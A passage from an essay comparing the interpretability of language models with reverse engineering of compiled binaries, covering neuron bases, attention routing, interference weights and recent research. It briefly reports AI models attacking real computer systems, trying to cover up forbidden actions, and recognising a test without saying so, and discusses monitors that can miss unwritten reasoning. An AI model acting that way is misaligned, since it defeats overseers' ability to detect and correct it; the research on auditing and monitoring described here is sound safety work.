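Researchers can also record every activation on any input they choose, change one activation, and see how the output changes. Analysts can do something similar with a binary in a debugger, but an execution trace contains nothing about code that didn't run. A recording of a network covers every unit, but it doesn't show how those units would behave on other inputs.

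Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) illustrate that gap in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents describe neurons in a language model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, they could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Experiments could therefore reach extremes that even a very large sample had missed.

### Where binaries are easier

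Disassemblers rely heavily on patterns that compilers usually produce, such as the standard opening of a function or the bounds check before a jump table. Training, by contrast, shapes a network through many small adjustments, and no engineer decides what each neuron represents. Some regularities still appear. Olah points out that the functions applied to each neuron's activation often encourage features to line up with single neurons, much as processors that work on bytes encourage programmers to store one thing per byte. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had to find this by experiment, whereas someone studying GCC can look up its patterns in its source code.

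A binary usually has original source code, so when a decompiler prints `func5`, someone could in principle find out that the programmer named the function `hash_find`. A network's features have no original names to recover, and even their number may depend on the size of the network. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small one might use one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If features can always divide further, there may be several reasonable bases for a network and no fact about which one is complete.

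Without an original to check against, researchers have little ground truth. They can create some by training a network for a known purpose, just as disassembler researchers do by compiling their own programs. For ordinary language models, they rely on indirect tests. In one, Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model a neuron's description and asked it to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text. The judge was right 95% of the time.

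That accuracy could still produce many false alarms in normal use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 passages, it would flag about 50 where the neuron doesn't fire and at most one where it does. ICFlowNet's score for computed calls had the same weakness.

In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. By comparison, hobbyists who rebuild a game's source code can require every byte to match.

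### Computed jumps and input-dependent routing

The layers of a language model run in a fixed order, but the information that passes between tokens depends on the input. Parts of the model called attention heads each compute a query vector *q* for one token and a key vector *k* for each token it can draw on. In GPT-2, an early language model, the score for a pair of tokens is *q*·*k*/8, and a higher score lets more information through. These scores determine where information moves, and they exist only while the model runs, like the target address of a computed jump in a program.

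A basis that describes what each token represents doesn't directly explain attention scores. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate dictionaries for queries and keys, in which about 10 to 20 features were active for each token. A single score can therefore depend on 100 to 400 pairs of features, and a model computes these scores for many heads and many pairs of tokens.

Routing in networks is still easier to study than computed jumps, because a researcher knows in advance which tokens an attention head can draw on and can record all the scores for any input. But knowing all the possible routes reveals little about which ones matter, as MIRRORBALL's lookup table showed for jumps.

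### Connections that do nothing

Networks also have a counterpart to the false instructions in a superset listing. In a language model, features in different layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds to. If an earlier feature *i* writes in direction *u*ᵢ and a later feature *j* reads in direction *r*ⱼ, the strength of the direct connection between them is

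*V*ⱼᵢ = *r*ⱼ·*u*ᵢ

Researchers call this a virtual weight. In the example with three features and two neurons, a later feature that reads in direction A has a virtual weight of 1 from A and −0.5 from each of B and C. The negative weights arise only because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Someone reading them would conclude that B and C suppress the later feature, but the network may have no use for that suppression. If B and C never occur together with A, the negative weights have no effect, because the later feature would be at zero without them and can't go lower.

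The problem grows with the number of features. If 100,000 earlier features connect to 100,000 later ones through a stream of 1,000 numbers, there are 10 billion virtual weights. The directions that determine them contain only 200 million numbers, so the network can't set each connection independently.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call the irrelevant or harmful connections interference weights and argue that these would remain even with a perfect feature basis. This is a more direct reason than the bounding argument to expect difficulty after the vocabulary is complete, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with binaries.

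They hope to identify these connections and remove them, which would make the model sparser and easier to read. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the network's error predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the network had been trained to implement. Turner and colleagues have since trained a one-layer language model to study interference weights in a more natural setting. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, they had already observed that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. As with an execution trace, however, another input might use a connection that looked idle.

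### What a unit responds to and what it does

A component's purpose can be hard to find in both binaries and networks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A basis that labelled each unit only by the inputs that activate it would therefore miss that this neuron makes "John" more likely.

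Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could interpret each one but would still have to work out how they combined.

The premise that networks are no easier than binaries is therefore too strong. Researchers don't have to locate instructions in a network, so the work that remains in disassembly can't be used as a minimum for networks. There is still good support for the weaker conclusion that even a complete list of features doesn't specify which features affect one another on a given input or what purpose their combined effect serves.

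### Networks that may already have a vocabulary

Researchers can partly test this conclusion now if neurons are readable without a learned dictionary. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that they are, and that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

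Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the company Goodfire, tested part of this idea by removing weak activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% in each pass raised the model's error measure by only 2.9%. Someone reading the network could therefore ignore most neurons in any given pass.

There can still be many neurons left to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues' own model kept 320 neurons per layer. At that rate, a reader would have to account for 12,800 active neurons on every token in a 40-layer model, even if each neuron had a perfect description.

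Readable neurons already have some practical value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. These results fall well short of explaining how a whole model works.

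### Working without a complete basis

Two large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but it now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

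Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can reason more without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons would apply even if a complete feature basis were certain to make networks understandable one day, so the change is only weak evidence for the bounding argument.

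One newer method doesn't use a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The pair scores better when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. This resembles checking a decompiler by recompiling its output.

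Rebuilding an activation from its text description is a weaker check than matching bytes, because the rebuilt activation is only approximate. The two models could also learn to use words in a way that lets them rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader, and the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with independent methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Malware analysts face a similar problem when a program detects their analysis environment. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

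AI models can also work on the weights directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, and it correctly identified the game the network had learned to play, Breakout. They then asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics without the usual training methods. Astra found a fault that made the model repeat its reasoning in loops, and it changed 0.016% of the weights, roughly 130,000 numbers. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

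Astra did this without anyone first building a feature basis, much as AI agents have rebuilt games without the original source code. Software can check the results of both tasks. Takehi and colleagues could measure the repair by rerunning the test, but a higher score doesn't show that Astra's account of the fault was complete.
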